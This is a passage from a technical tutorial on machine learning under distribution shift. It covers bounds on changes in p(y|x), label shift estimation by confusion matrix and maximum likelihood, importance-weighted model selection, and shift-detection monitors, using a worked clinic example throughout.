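R_t(h) − E_s[w(x) ℓ(h(x), y)] = ∫ Σ_y ℓ(h(x), y) [p_t(y|x) − p_s(y|x)] p_t(x) dx
```

At each x, the increases in label probability add up to TV(x), and so do the decreases. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the sum over y is therefore between −TV(x) and TV(x), and

```
|R_t(h) − E_s[w(x) ℓ(h(x), y)]| ≤ Γ,   where Γ = ∫ TV(x) p_t(x) dx
```

Γ is the average change in p(y|x) over deployment cases. If the clinic assumes that Γ is at most 0.05, the covariate shift estimate of 16.5% becomes a range from 11.5% to 21.5%. The range cannot be narrowed without further assumptions, because changes of this size can produce every value in it.

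The label shift explanation of the clinic's data corresponds to Γ = 0.15, three times the assumed limit. The error under this explanation is 12.0%, which still falls within the range because the higher risk of illness reduces errors among positive patients and adds errors among negative ones. The bound allows for the worst case, in which such changes do not offset each other.

Older bounds contain a similar term. Tian's (2024) slides *Lecture 2* present a result by Ben-David and colleagues that adds the average change in the labelling function to the total variation distance between the input distributions. That distance is 0.21 in the clinic, so the same reasoning limits the unweighted model's error to at most 15% + 5% + 21% = 41%. Weighting removes the 21 points and corrects the 15% to 16.5%.

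Sampling error and gaps in source coverage add to the uncertainty from Γ. With 1,000 source patients, the standard error of the weighted estimate is about 1.3 points, which widens the range to roughly 9% to 24% at 95% confidence. More data would reduce only the sampling error. Where the source has no cases, the upper limit rises by the full share of deployment patients who are uncovered. In the earlier example of a source without old patients, the young contribute an error of 2% and the old make up 60% of deployment, so the range is 2% to 62% even if Γ is 0 for the young.

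### Where a limit on the change could come from

The unlabelled inputs cannot supply a value for Γ, so it has to come from other evidence.

If the written labelling rule has changed, the new version may specify which cases are affected. Suppose a hospital revises its definition of a complication only for patients with diabetes, and 5% of deployment patients have diabetes. If nothing else has changed, Γ is at most 0.05. Unlabelled inputs are useful here because they show how common the affected cases are.

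If the rule has changed informally, the hospital can ask its current staff to relabel a sample of old source records. Apart from sampling error, the part of Γ that comes from labelling is at most the weighted share of labels they change. Relabelling would not reveal a change in the disease itself.

Labelled data from earlier sites or years show how much the relation between inputs and labels has varied. For each site or year, a developer can compare the weighted estimate of the model's error with its actual error. The gap is only a lower limit on Γ for that site or year, because changes in opposite directions cancel, but the gaps indicate how far the same model's weighted estimate may be from its actual error at a new site. This assumes that the new site is no more unusual than the old ones.

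A published disease frequency can show that a proposed limit is too low. Covariate shift implies that 64.8% of the clinic's deployment patients are ill. If a registry reports 80% for the same patients, Γ must be at least 0.15, which rules out a limit of 0.05.

Ben-David and colleagues ask for assumptions that an expert in the field can judge, that are mathematically precise, and that are strong enough to guarantee a result. A limit on Γ meets the last two requirements but only partly meets the first, because a doctor may find it easier to say which patients have changed than to give an average over all of them.

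When nobody can justify a value for Γ, the developer can instead calculate the largest average change that would keep the error acceptable. If the clinic accepts an error of up to 20%, the estimate of 16.5% allows an average change of up to 0.035. A doctor who thinks the risk of illness may have changed by 10 percentage points for half of the patients has a reason to collect labels, because Γ would then be 0.05, which is above that limit.

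## Correcting a changed input-label relation by assuming its form

A limit on the average change in p(y|x) gives only a range of possible errors. If the developer also knows what form the change takes, unlabelled deployment inputs may be enough to correct it. Label shift is the simplest case, since p(y|x) changes only because some classes become more common and others rarer.

### Solving for the new class frequencies

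Under label shift, each class keeps its distribution of inputs. The deployment inputs must therefore be a mixture of the source classes in new proportions:

```
p_t(x) = Σ_y p_s(x|y) p_t(y)
```

The labelled source data provide p_s(x|y) and the unlabelled deployment inputs provide p_t(x), so only the class frequencies p_t(y) are unknown. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows that these frequencies have a unique solution if the class distributions p_s(x|y) are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Two classes meet this condition whenever their distributions differ. With three diseases, the condition fails if the symptoms of the third are distributed like those of an equal mix of the first two. A hospital where everyone had the third disease would then have the same distribution of symptoms as one split evenly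 between the other two.

Solving this equation for every possible x is impractical when x is an image. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, replace x with the prediction ŷ of any fixed classifier. Since ŷ depends only on x, its distribution within each class also stays the same, and

```
p_t(ŷ) = Σ_y p_s(ŷ|y) p_t(y) = Σ_y p_s(ŷ, y) w(y)        where w(y) = p_t(y)/p_s(y)

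In matrix form:   μ = C w,   so   w = C⁻¹ μ
```

The confusion matrix C holds the joint frequencies of predictions and labels in held-out source data, and the vector μ holds the frequencies of predictions in deployment.

In the clinic with the rapid test, 45% of source patients are ill and test positive, 10% are healthy and test positive, 5% are ill and test negative, and 40% are healthy and test negative. In deployment, 76% test positive. The equations are

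```
0.45 w(ill) + 0.10 w(healthy) = 0.76        (positive tests)
0.05 w(ill) + 0.40 w(healthy) = 0.24        (negative tests)
```

Subtracting the second equation from four times the first gives 1.75 w(ill) = 2.80, so w(ill) = 1.6 and w(healthy) = 0.4. Half of the source patients are ill, so the deployment prevalence is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, or 80%.

The classifier can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as C is invertible and every deployment class occurs in the source. The developer can then train a new model with the weights, or keep the old model and correct its probabilities with Bayes' rule. Correcting the probabilities suits networks that fit every training example, because training with importance weights may have no lasting effect on such networks.

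### When the confusion matrix is too close to singular

If the test were positive equally often for ill and healthy patients, the two columns of C would be proportional and the equations would have no unique solution. A test that is only slightly informative causes large errors. With two classes, the estimated prevalence is

```
(share of positive tests − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)
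```

The clinic's test has rates of 90% and 20%, so an error in the share of positive tests is multiplied by 1/(0.9 − 0.2) ≈ 1.4 in the prevalence estimate. With 1,000 deployment patients and exactly known rates, the estimate's standard error is 1.9 percentage points. For a test with rates of 55% and 45%, the factor is 10 and the standard error is 16 points.

With more classes, the smallest singular value of C, σ, plays the role of this difference. It is the smallest factor by which C can shrink a change in the weights, so a low σ means that very different weights can produce almost the same predictions. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

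```
‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (constant/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n_s / n_s + k log n_t / n_t)
```

where k is the number of classes. Even a perfect classifier only achieves a σ equal to the frequency of the rarest source class, so rare classes always make the weights harder to estimate.

The matrix is too close to singular when its sampling error is about as large as σ. The proof requires the error to be at most σ/2, which holds if n_s > 80 log(n_s)/σ². If half the source patients are ill, that takes about 5,800 source cases for the clinic's test (σ = 0.35) and about 414,000 for the weaker one (σ = 0.05). These figures are conservative. A more practical check is to resample the source data and see whether the weights remain stable. Lipton and colleagues set a threshold for σ in advance and give every class a weight of 1 if σ falls below it.

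If the classifier never predicts a rare class, they suggest replacing the counts of predicted labels with the classifier's average probabilities. They also suggest merging classes that the classifier confuses, which may make C invertible but hides the classes' separate frequencies. Sampling error can make a weight negative, and they set such weights to zero because a negative weight would reward the model for errors.

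### Maximum likelihood

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), use the classifier's probabilities instead of its predicted labels. Their procedure starts from the source class frequencies and repeats two steps:

1. Correct the class probabilities of each deployment case by Bayes' rule, using the current estimate of the frequencies.
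2. Average the corrected probabilities over all deployment cases to get a new estimate.

This is an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which increases the likelihood of the deployment inputs at every round. In the clinic, the estimated prevalence rises from 50% to 64.8%, then 72.3%, 76.0%, 77.8% and eventually 80%. The first round gives the covariate shift answer because it still uses the source value of p(y|x), which later rounds update.

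Saerens and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated data with 20 inputs. They trained a small neural network on 500 cases of each of two classes, then changed the class frequencies in test sets of 1,000 cases. The averages over ten runs include:

| True share of class 1 | Maximum likelihood | Confusion matrix | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected by maximum likelihood | Accuracy, corrected with true shares |
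|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

Both methods underestimated the size of the shift, probably because the network looked more reliable on its training cases than on new ones. Using held-out source data, as Lipton and colleagues do for the confusion matrix, would avoid this problem. Despite the underestimate, the maximum-likelihood correction recovered most of the lost accuracy.

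The maximum likelihood estimate depends on the model's calibration. If the clinic's model gave a probability of almost 100% after a positive test and almost 0% after a negative one, the estimated prevalence would be 76%, the share of positive tests. If the model gave 70% and 30%, the estimate would rise to 100%. Garg and colleagues (2020) prove that the estimate converges to the true value if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix, computed from predicted probabilities, is invertible.

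In experiments by Garg and colleagues on simulated data and images, maximum likelihood with a calibrated classifier had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower than the confusion-matrix method's. The advantage came from the detail in the predicted probabilities. A confusion matrix treats a 51% prediction and a 99% prediction alike, and when they gave maximum likelihood only this coarse information, the two methods performed about equally. Maximum likelihood is therefore worth the extra step of calibration, but the confusion matrix is a safe default when the classifier is uncalibrated.

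### Regularised weights

With few deployment inputs, either estimate may be too noisy to use in full. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, therefore estimate the departure from equal weights, θ = w − 1, with a penalty on its size:

```
θ̂ = the θ that minimises ‖C θ − (μ − C 1)‖ + Δ ‖θ‖
ŵ = 1 + λ θ̂,   with λ between 0 and 1
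```

Here 1 is a vector of ones and Δ reflects the uncertainty in C. Setting λ = 0 means no weighting. Leaving out logarithmic factors, their theory suggests using the full estimate once

```
n_t ≥ 1 / [θ_max² (σ − 1/√n_s)²]
```

where θ_max is the largest value of ‖θ‖ that the developer wants to guard against. With 1,000 source cases and the clinic's actual shift of ‖θ‖ = 0.85 as θ_max, this takes only 14 deployment patients for the good test but about 4,100 for the weak one.

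In an experiment on handwritten digits with 1,000 source images, training without weights worked best when there were very few deployment images. Partial weights worked best with 10 to 500 deployment images, and full weights with more than 1,000. The estimator is also the default in *RLSbench* (2023), a benchmark for cases where label shift holds only approximately. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues bound the extra error in such cases by a term proportional to the average relative change in p(x|y), which cannot be measured without deployment labels.

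### When the inputs also change within each class

*Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2013) allows p(x|y) to change as well. It uses weights only to correct the label frequencies and corrects changes within a class by transforming the source inputs, though it is often cited as a weighting method for both kinds of shift.

| Case | p(y) | p(x\|y) | Correction |
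|---|---|---|---|
| Target shift (label shift) | Changes | Same | Weight source cases by label |
| Conditional shift | Same | Changes in a restricted way | Transform source inputs |
| Generalised target shift | Changes | Changes in a restricted way | Transform and weight |

In each case, the method fits weights or transformations that make the distribution of the source inputs match that of the deployment inputs. It compares the two using kernel averages, as in kernel mean matching, but gives all source examples with the same label the same weight.

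*Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2020) explains that an arbitrary change in p(x|y) is generally not identified, but that some restricted changes are. The main example is a location-scale change, which shifts the inputs of each class by a constant and rescales them.

Suppose a blood marker follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for healthy patients and 4 for ill ones, and 30% of source patients are ill. In deployment, 70% of the values cluster around 1 and 30% around 5. If the prevalence has not changed, the larger cluster must be the healthy patients. Both classes have then moved up by 1, so the developer adds 1 to every source value and trains on the shifted values.

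If the prevalence may have changed too, a second explanation is that 70% of patients are now ill, healthy patients' readings have risen by 5, and ill patients' readings have fallen by 3. Both explanations fit the deployment inputs exactly. The developer can identify changes in both prevalence and readings only if the two classes' distributions differ in shape in a way that shifting and stretching cannot remove, or if they restrict the possible changes further. In this example, it would be enough to know that a new machine adds the same amount to every reading.

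The 2013 paper reports that its methods were effective on simulated and real data, but they do not scale well. Lipton and colleagues compared its label shift method with their own on handwritten digits. The 2013 method could handle at most about 8,000 training images, and its error fell more slowly as the sample grew.

### Label shift in learned features

Label shift in the original inputs is implausible when a network is trained on computer-generated images and deployed on photographs, because the two kinds of image hardly overlap. Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, assume only that some features z = g(x) satisfy p_s(z|y) = p_t(z|y). They call this generalised label shift.

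The assumption also repairs a flaw in methods such as DANN, which force the features to have the same distribution in both populations. If the features match, so do the predictions. In the clinic's populations, a model that made no source errors would predict illness for 50% of patients in both places, so it would be wrong for at least 30% of deployment patients when 80% are ill. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead match the deployment features to the source features after weighting each class by w(y). Each epoch of training has two parts:

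1. Update the network to classify the source cases accurately and to make the weighted source features resemble the deployment features.
2. Estimate w from the confusion matrix, requiring non-negative weights that average 1 over the source, and average the result with the previous weights.

Over 100 tasks with different label frequencies, the weights improved DANN's performance by 6.55% on average, compared with 8.14% for the true weights. The gains were largest where the label frequencies differed most.

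If the features satisfy the assumption, the source and deployment errors add up to at most twice the source error of the worst-classified class. But features can satisfy the assumption and still be useless, as a constant feature does. A good match also doesn't prove that the assumption holds. If the network makes no source errors and its features match perfectly under some wrong set of weights, the confusion matrix returns those same wrong weights. For example, a network could match photographs of cats to computer-generated dogs, and the mistake would not be detectable from the weights.

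### Continuous outcomes

If y is a continuous quantity, such as blood pressure, the weight w(y) is a function instead of a short list of numbers. Liu and Guo estimate it by choosing a smooth function that makes the weighted kernel averages of the source inputs match the kernel averages of the deployment inputs. A penalty on the roughness of w is essential because very different weight functions can produce almost the same distribution of inputs.

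Suppose x is y plus normal noise with standard deviation 1, and the source outcomes are spread evenly over a wide range. If the weights rise and fall by 50% with a period of 10 units, the density of x rises and falls by about 41%. With a period of 2 units, the density varies by only about 0.4%, so you would need a very large sample to see the pattern.

Liu and Guo prove that the error of the estimated weights shrinks like n^(−ι/(2ι+2)), where n is the sample size and ι measures how regular the true weight function is, and that no method can guarantee a faster rate under their assumptions. For ι = 1, the rate is n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. If the sample for estimating the weights is large enough, the error of the final regression shrinks at the same rate as it would without any shift. Otherwise, errors in the weights dominate. The guarantee fails if the true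 weight function is too rough for the chosen kernel.

### Hidden factors in linear models

A hidden factor that affects both inputs and outcome can also change p(y|x). Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2026), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, study this in a linear model:

```
y = β·x + γ·E + U
x = Θ Z + Δ E + W
```

E is a hidden factor whose distribution differs between source and deployment. Z is another hidden factor, whose distribution stays the same, and U and W are noise. The coefficients never change, but the best linear predictor does, because x carries partial information about E, and how much it carries depends on how much E varies. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues point out that weighting by p_t(x)/p_s(x) does not correct for this change.

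Their estimator looks for a few combinations V of the inputs, and coefficients α for them, that minimise

```
source squared error + v ‖α‖² + (η/2) ‖Vᵀ (M_t − M_s) V‖²
```

where M_s and M_t are the average values of x xᵀ in the two populations. The last term discourages combinations whose spread has changed. When η is large, nearly all solutions avoid the directions affected by E. The increase in error from source to deployment is then close to the smallest increase that any linear model avoiding those directions could achieve.

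However, this smallest increase may still be large. Suppose one input is x₁ = E + W, where E and W are normal with variance 1 in the source, and the variance of E rises to 9 in deployment. The part of the outcome not explained by the other inputs could be E (if β = 0 and γ = 1 for this input) or W (if β = 1 and γ = −1). The source data and the deployment inputs look identical in both cases. Ordinary regression predicts 0.5x₁ and has a mean squared error of 2.5 in deployment, with or without covariate shift weights. Dropping x₁, as the penalty encourages, reduces the error to 1 if the unexplained part is W but raises it to 9 if it is E.

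### Mixtures of hidden concepts

Another way to restrict the change is to assume that the data mix several hidden concepts k, each with its own fixed relation p(y|x, k), and that only the concepts' frequencies change. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a stronger model learns from a weaker model's answers, used as training labels. Researchers study it as a model of how humans might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

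Here the source data are the strong model's original answers, and the deployment distribution describes the answers it should give after alignment. The paper assumes that p(x) is the same in both, so unlabelled inputs contain no information about the change. The developer needs the weak model's labels as well. Somerstep and colleagues examine three ways to use them:

- Weak training fits the strong model to a combination of weak labels and source data. It does not converge to the right answer in general, because both are biased. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo did not learn any mathematical reasoning this way.
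- Label refinement shows the strong model some weakly labelled examples and asks it for new labels. The examples help it infer the right concept, but usually not with certainty. If it chooses the right concept 90% of the time, 10% of the refined labels come from wrong concepts, however many questions the developer refines.
- A deconvolution procedure does converge to the right answer, but it is idealised and may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

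Refinement error has the same structure as label shift. The concept frequencies in the refined labels are the true frequencies multiplied by a confusion matrix, but nobody observes the concepts, so the matrix can't be estimated by counting.

### What unlabelled inputs can test

The label shift assumption is partly testable. Under this assumption, the share of positives on the clinic's test must lie between 20% (nobody ill) and 90% (everybody ill), so label shift alone could not explain a large deployment sample in which only 10% tested positive.

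Using more inputs makes the check stricter. Suppose 60% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones have a fever. The 80% prevalence estimated from the rapid test then implies that 50% of deployment patients have a fever. If only 30% do, the fever data imply a prevalence of 40%, which contradicts the rapid-test estimate. Lipton and colleagues propose a general version of this check, which weights the source cases by the estimated w(y) and uses a kernel to test whether their inputs still differ from the deployment inputs by more than sampling error would explain.

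Passing the test does not prove label shift, since the clinic's 76% positive rate fits covariate shift equally well. Apart from overlap, covariate shift cannot be tested from unlabelled inputs, because any p_t(x) combined with the old p(y|x) gives a valid joint distribution.

| Assumption | Unlabelled inputs can contradict it by showing | They cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Nothing, though they can reveal a lack of overlap | Whether p(y\|x) has changed |
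| Label shift | Inputs that no mix of the source classes can produce | Whether a mix that fits is the right explanation |
| Location-scale change | Inputs that no mix of moved and stretched classes can produce | Which cluster is which class, if the classes have the same shape |
| Generalised label shift | Feature differences that remain after weighting | Whether training matched the right classes |
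| Label shift with continuous outcomes | Inputs that no mix over source outcomes can produce | Fine detail in the weights |
| Linear model with a hidden factor | Changes in spread in more directions than the factor could affect | Whether dropping those directions helps |
| Hidden concepts with fixed p(x) | Any change in p(x) | Whether the concept frequencies have changed |

Saerens and colleagues test only whether class frequencies have changed, by comparing the likelihood of the deployment inputs under the old and new frequencies. Their test detected a change in all ten runs at every altered frequency and raised no false alarms in the ten runs without a change. But the test assumes label shift, and covariate shift may also produce a significant result. Only labelled deployment cases can confirm which shift occurred.

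### Causes and selection

The inputs alone often cannot show which assumption holds, so the choice depends on how the data arise. The natural first assumption is label shift if the label causes the inputs, and covariate shift if the inputs cause the label. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components* explains that if the inputs cause the label but p(y|x) still changes, p(x) contains no information about the new p(y|x). The change can then hardly be corrected unless it takes a specific form, such as random label flips.

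Choosing a correction from the direction of causation can go wrong if the data are selected. Zhang and colleagues (2020) give the example of clinics that receive patients according to symptom severity. The disease still causes the symptoms, but selection acts on the symptoms, so p(x) differs between clinics while p(y|x) stays the same. Covariate shift weighting is then the right correction.

The same applies to the rapid test. If positive tests became more common because the disease spread, the label shift estimate of 12.0% is appropriate. If they became more common because a triage nurse began to send more test-positive patients to the clinic, the covariate shift estimate of 16.5% is appropriate. The developer should therefore ask what changed between the two populations, as well as which variables cause which. Neither estimate is reliable if both changes happened at once or if an unrecorded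 factor affects both the inputs and the label.

With labelled data from several earlier sites, a developer can check whether p(x|y) or p(y|x) was more stable across them. Zhang and colleagues automate this by learning a graph of which parts of the joint distribution vary between sites, then adapting only the varying parts that matter for predicting the label. This works if the new site differs from the earlier ones in the same ways that they differ from each other.

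## Estimating accuracy and choosing models without deployment labels

Once a developer has chosen an assumption about the shift, unlabelled deployment inputs can help them decide which of several trained models to use and whether that model is accurate enough. Choosing between models is easier, because an error that raises or lowers every model's estimated accuracy by the same amount doesn't change their ranking.

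### Importance-weighted validation

The basic method keeps some labelled source cases out of training and computes each finished model's weighted risk on them. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, adapt this to small datasets. They split the source data into k parts, train a model on all parts except one, weight its losses on the remaining part, and repeat this for every part:

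```
(1/k) Σ_j (1/n_j) Σ_(i in part j) w(x_i) ℓ(h_−j(x_i), y_i)
```

Here n_j is the size of part j and h_−j is the model trained without it. If every part contains a single case, the expected value of this estimate equals the expected deployment risk of a model trained on n − 1 cases. This is because the held-out case is independent of the model trained on the others, so we can treat that model as fixed and apply the importance-weighting identity. The argument works for any loss, model and training method, but it requires covariate shift, overlap and known weights. Under label shift, the same argument holds with p_t(y)/p_s(y) as the weight.

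Sugiyama and colleagues used weighted cross-validation to choose the exponent λ that flattens the training weights. In a simulated regression with known weights, this gave an average deployment error of 0.077, compared with 0.356 for ordinary cross-validation and 0.069 for the best λ for each sample. The gains on real data were much smaller. On 14 datasets of brain recordings from five people, weighted cross-validation did better than no weighting on five datasets and worse on one. It did better than ordinary cross-validation on three and worse on none, but each of these improvements amounted to one or two test cases out of 112.

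The standard error for n held-out cases is the standard deviation of w(x_i) ℓ_i divided by √n. (For cross-validation this is only approximate, because the models share training data.) It is 1.87 percentage points for the diagnostic model in the two-group example with 1,000 cases. Suppose a second model is wrong for 10% of the young and 15% of the old, instead of 5% and 20%:

| Model | Source error | Deployment error | Estimate with weights of 0.75 and 2 |
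|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8% | 14% | 11% |
| Second | 11% | 13% | 12% |

The first model scores better in ordinary validation, but correct weighting reverses the ranking. If the models disagree on as few patients as these error rates allow, the standard error of the gap between them is 1.0 point. It would be 2.5 points if each model had its own 1,000 test cases, so comparing them on the same cases is more precise. Even with shared cases, the developer would need about 4,000 for the one-point gap to be twice its standard error.

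The last column uses estimated weights of 0.75 for the young and 2 for the old, instead of 0.5 and 3. These weights still average 1, but they lead to choosing the other model. In general, errors in the weights change the estimated gap between models A and B by the source average of (ŵ − w)(ℓ_A − ℓ_B), so they matter only for cases where the two models' losses differ.

When a developer compares many models, the lowest error estimate is also partly due to luck. If 50 equally good models had independent estimates with a standard error of 1.87 points, the lowest would be about 4 points too low on average. Testing all the models on the same cases reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, so the final error estimate should come from cases that weren't used to choose the model.

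### Using the same weights twice

It is tempting to estimate the weights once and use them for both training and validation. The straight line fitted to y = x² shows the danger. The source inputs centre on 0 and the deployment inputs on 1, but suppose the estimated weights overshoot and make the source resemble a population centred on 2. With unlimited data, the results are:

| Exponent λ in training | Fitted line | Error according to the same weights | Actual deployment error |
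|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | y = 1 | 34 | 7 |
| 0.5 | y = 2x | 7 | 2 |
| 1 | y = 4x − 3 | 2 | 7 |

Validation selects λ = 1 and estimates an error of 2, but the actual error is 7, no better than without weighting. Training with the full weights fits the line to the wrong population, and validation can't reveal the mistake because it measures error in that same population.

It is safer to estimate the validation weights from source and deployment cases not used for the training weights, preferably with a different type of method. The two sets of weights are then less likely to have the same errors, although they still will if both leave out the same important variable. Sugiyama and colleagues used the same estimated densities for training and validation in their brain-recording experiments, so those experiments do not show how much separate weights would help.

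### Deep embedded validation

For images and text, weights based on the raw inputs are often too variable for validation. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposes deep embedded validation (DEV), which computes separate weights for each candidate network from that network's features. A small classifier learns to distinguish source from deployment features, and its odds give the weights in the usual way.

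DEV also reduces the noise with a control variate, a quantity whose true average is known and whose sample average therefore reveals part of the sampling error. Here that quantity is the weight itself, which should average 1:

```
estimate = average of w_i ℓ_i + η × (average of w_i − 1)
η        = −Cov(wℓ, w) / Var(w)
```

In the two-group example, η is −0.23. If the held-out sample contains 220 old patients instead of 200, the average weight is 1.05 and the weighted error averages 15.15%. The correction subtracts 0.23 × 0.05, or 1.15 percentage points, which gives the true error of 14%. The correction reduces the standard error from 1.87 to 1.72 points. Normalising the weights instead reduces it to 1.75 points.

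The features are a more serious concern. The paper calls the estimate unbiased, but this requires p(y|features) to be the same in both populations. In the earlier example, 20% of the young patients with a symptom and 60% of the old ones are ill. One network discards age and predicts that all of these patients are healthy, while another keeps age and predicts that the old are ill.

| Network | DEV estimate | Actual deployment error |
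|---|---|---|
| Discards age | 28% | 44% |
| Keeps age | 32% | 32% |

DEV chooses the worse network because that network discards age, so weights computed from its features cannot correct for the shift. This is a real risk for networks trained to make the two populations' features match, the kind DEV was designed to compare.

### Combining models instead of choosing one

Dinu, Holzleitner and colleagues (2022), in *Ensemble Learning for Domain Adaptation by Importance Weighted Least Squares*, combine all the candidate models f_1, ..., f_l into a single prediction Σ_i c_i f_i(x). For a single numerical outcome, the coefficients that minimise the squared deployment error solve a small linear system:

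```
G c = g
G_ij = average of f_i(x) f_j(x) over the deployment inputs
g_i  = average of w(x) y f_i(x) over the labelled source cases
```

Only g requires labels and importance weights. With correct weights, the method can combine two poor models into a good one. For the lines y = 1 and y = 4x − 3 from the earlier table, the equations are c_1 + c_2 = 2 and c_1 + 17c_2 = 10. Solving them gives c_1 = 1.5 and c_2 = 0.5, so the combined model is y = 2x. Its error is 2, compared with 7 for each original line.

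Dinu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

```
excess error of the combination
  ≤ 2 × excess error of the best possible combination + C log(1/δ) (1/n + 1/m)
```

where n is the number of source cases, m is the number of deployment inputs, and the excess error is measured relative to the true regression function. The guarantee assumes covariate shift, squared loss and a bounded density ratio. C does not depend on n, m or δ, but it may be large, and the bound has no separate term for errors in the estimated weights.

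For the experiments, the researchers trained almost 12,000 models using a range of adaptation methods and settings. The table shows the average accuracy in deployment:

| Dataset | No adaptation | Model chosen by weighted validation | Model chosen by DEV | Majority vote of all models | Weighted combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed Moons (simulated) | 80.3% | 82.7% | 82.7% | 80.8% | 89.4% |
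| Amazon Reviews (text) | 75.1% | 74.6% | 67.4% | 77.6% | 77.3% |
| MiniDomainNet (images) | 67.5% | 66.6% | 59.5% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Sleep-EDF (brain recordings) | 66.2% | 70.6% | 67.7% | 71.1% | 71.9% |
| HHAR (movement sensors) | 72.6% | 74.1% | 71.6% | 77.2% | 78.1% |
| UCI-HAR (movement sensors) | 77.4% | 77.9% | 77.6% | 82.8% | 83.2% |
| WISDM (movement sensors) | 73.5% | 74.0% | 73.9% | 76.7% | 76.6% |

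The weighted combination beat both selection methods on every dataset. But outside the simulated data, a plain majority vote was always within a percentage point of it, so most of the benefit seems to come from combining models rather than from the importance weights. DEV never did better than ordinary weighted validation, and on three datasets it chose models that were less accurate on average than one without adaptation. In the original DEV paper, by contrast, the selected models came close to those chosen with deployment labels.

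Hu, Luo and colleagues (2024) stress in *Towards Reliable Model Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that it is important to avoid selecting the worst candidate. They found that a simple selection method based on an ensemble of the candidates does this, which is consistent with the good results of majority voting here.

### Average thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimates accuracy without importance weights:

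1. Score each held-out source case by the model's confidence, for example its highest class probability.
2. Find the threshold below which the share of source cases equals the model's source error.
3. Take the share of deployment inputs below this threshold as the estimated deployment error.

Suppose a model misclassifies 80 of 1,000 source cases, and exactly 80 of them have confidence scores below 0.62. If 140 of 1,000 deployment inputs score below 0.62, the estimated deployment error is 14%. The source cases below the threshold need not be the ones the model misclassified, since only the totals have to match.

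A simpler method uses the model's average confidence as the estimate of its accuracy. This works if the model is calibrated in deployment, but networks calibrated on source data often aren't calibrated on new data. ATC instead requires that the fraction of cases above the source threshold still match the model's accuracy. Garg and colleagues tested it on image and text datasets with artificial corruptions, newly collected test sets and unfamiliar subpopulations. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

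The threshold can fail even under covariate shift. In the clinic with the rapid test, a calibrated model is 82% confident after a positive test and 89% confident after a negative one. The source error is 15%, so the threshold has to separate out the least confident 15% of source patients, all of whom tested positive. If we break ties at random, that is 15/55 of the patients who tested positive. In deployment, 76% of patients test positive, so the estimated error is 15/55 × 76% = 20.7%. The actual error is 16.5% under covariate shift and 12.0% under label shift. Average confidence gives 16.5%, which is correct under covariate shift because the model is calibrated.

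### Monitoring by disagreement

A monitor has a more modest aim than an accuracy estimate, which is to raise an alarm when the model may be failing. The detector by Nguyen and colleagues, called CALD, was built for prior-fitted networks such as TabPFN and TabICL. These models learn a new task from a table of labelled examples supplied with each query, without any further training. CALD first establishes what is normal for source data:

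1. Set aside a fixed "anchor" set of 128 labelled source cases.
2. Draw a batch of 128 other source cases and record the model's predictions for them.
3. Retrain the last part of the network for 50 steps with two goals: predicting the anchor labels correctly and contradicting its own recorded predictions on the batch.
4. Record the final loss on the anchor set, restore the original network, and repeat with new batches until there are K = 50 such losses.

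In deployment, CALD repeats steps 2 and 3 with a batch of unlabelled cases. It raises an alarm if the anchor loss is below the 5% quantile of the recorded losses. Contradicting the earlier predictions interferes with predicting the anchor labels, which keeps the anchor loss high. This interference is usually weaker on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones, so the loss falls further.

With α = 5% and K = 50, the bound on false alarms, α + 1/(K + 1), is about 7%. A hospital that checks one batch a week can expect up to three or four false alarms a year. The bound holds only for settings fixed in advance. In the main experiments, Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each dataset, partly using batches known to have shifted. A fixed learning rate gave almost the same average AUC and a false alarm rate of 6% to 7%, but the AUC on individual datasets changed by as much as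 0.32.

They tested CALD on 14 datasets, half of them with harmful shifts, defined as a fall in accuracy of more than 4.8 percentage points. With TabICL, CALD detected at least 99% of the shifted batches on six of the seven harmful datasets and 71% on the seventh. With TabPFN, it detected only 19% on a dataset of tissue images and 46% on one of bird photographs. Both versions raised alarms on nearly every batch from two harmless datasets. On one of these, a dataset of hospital readmissions, the model had become slightly more accurate.

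Simple confidence scores are strong competitors. Averaged over the datasets, CALD with TabICL detected 95% of harmful batches and stayed silent on 57% of harmless ones. The model's highest class probability, used as an alarm score, achieved 95% and 45% with far less computation. In a separate experiment with TabPFN and a fixed learning rate, Nguyen and colleagues also tested the drop in confidence between source and deployment, which is closely related to the accuracy estimates above. Averaging their results by dataset gives:

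| Alarm rule | Harmful batches detected | Harmless batches without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| CALD | 80% | 50% |
| Drop in confidence | 97% | 76% |
| Alarm only if both agree | 77% | 83% |

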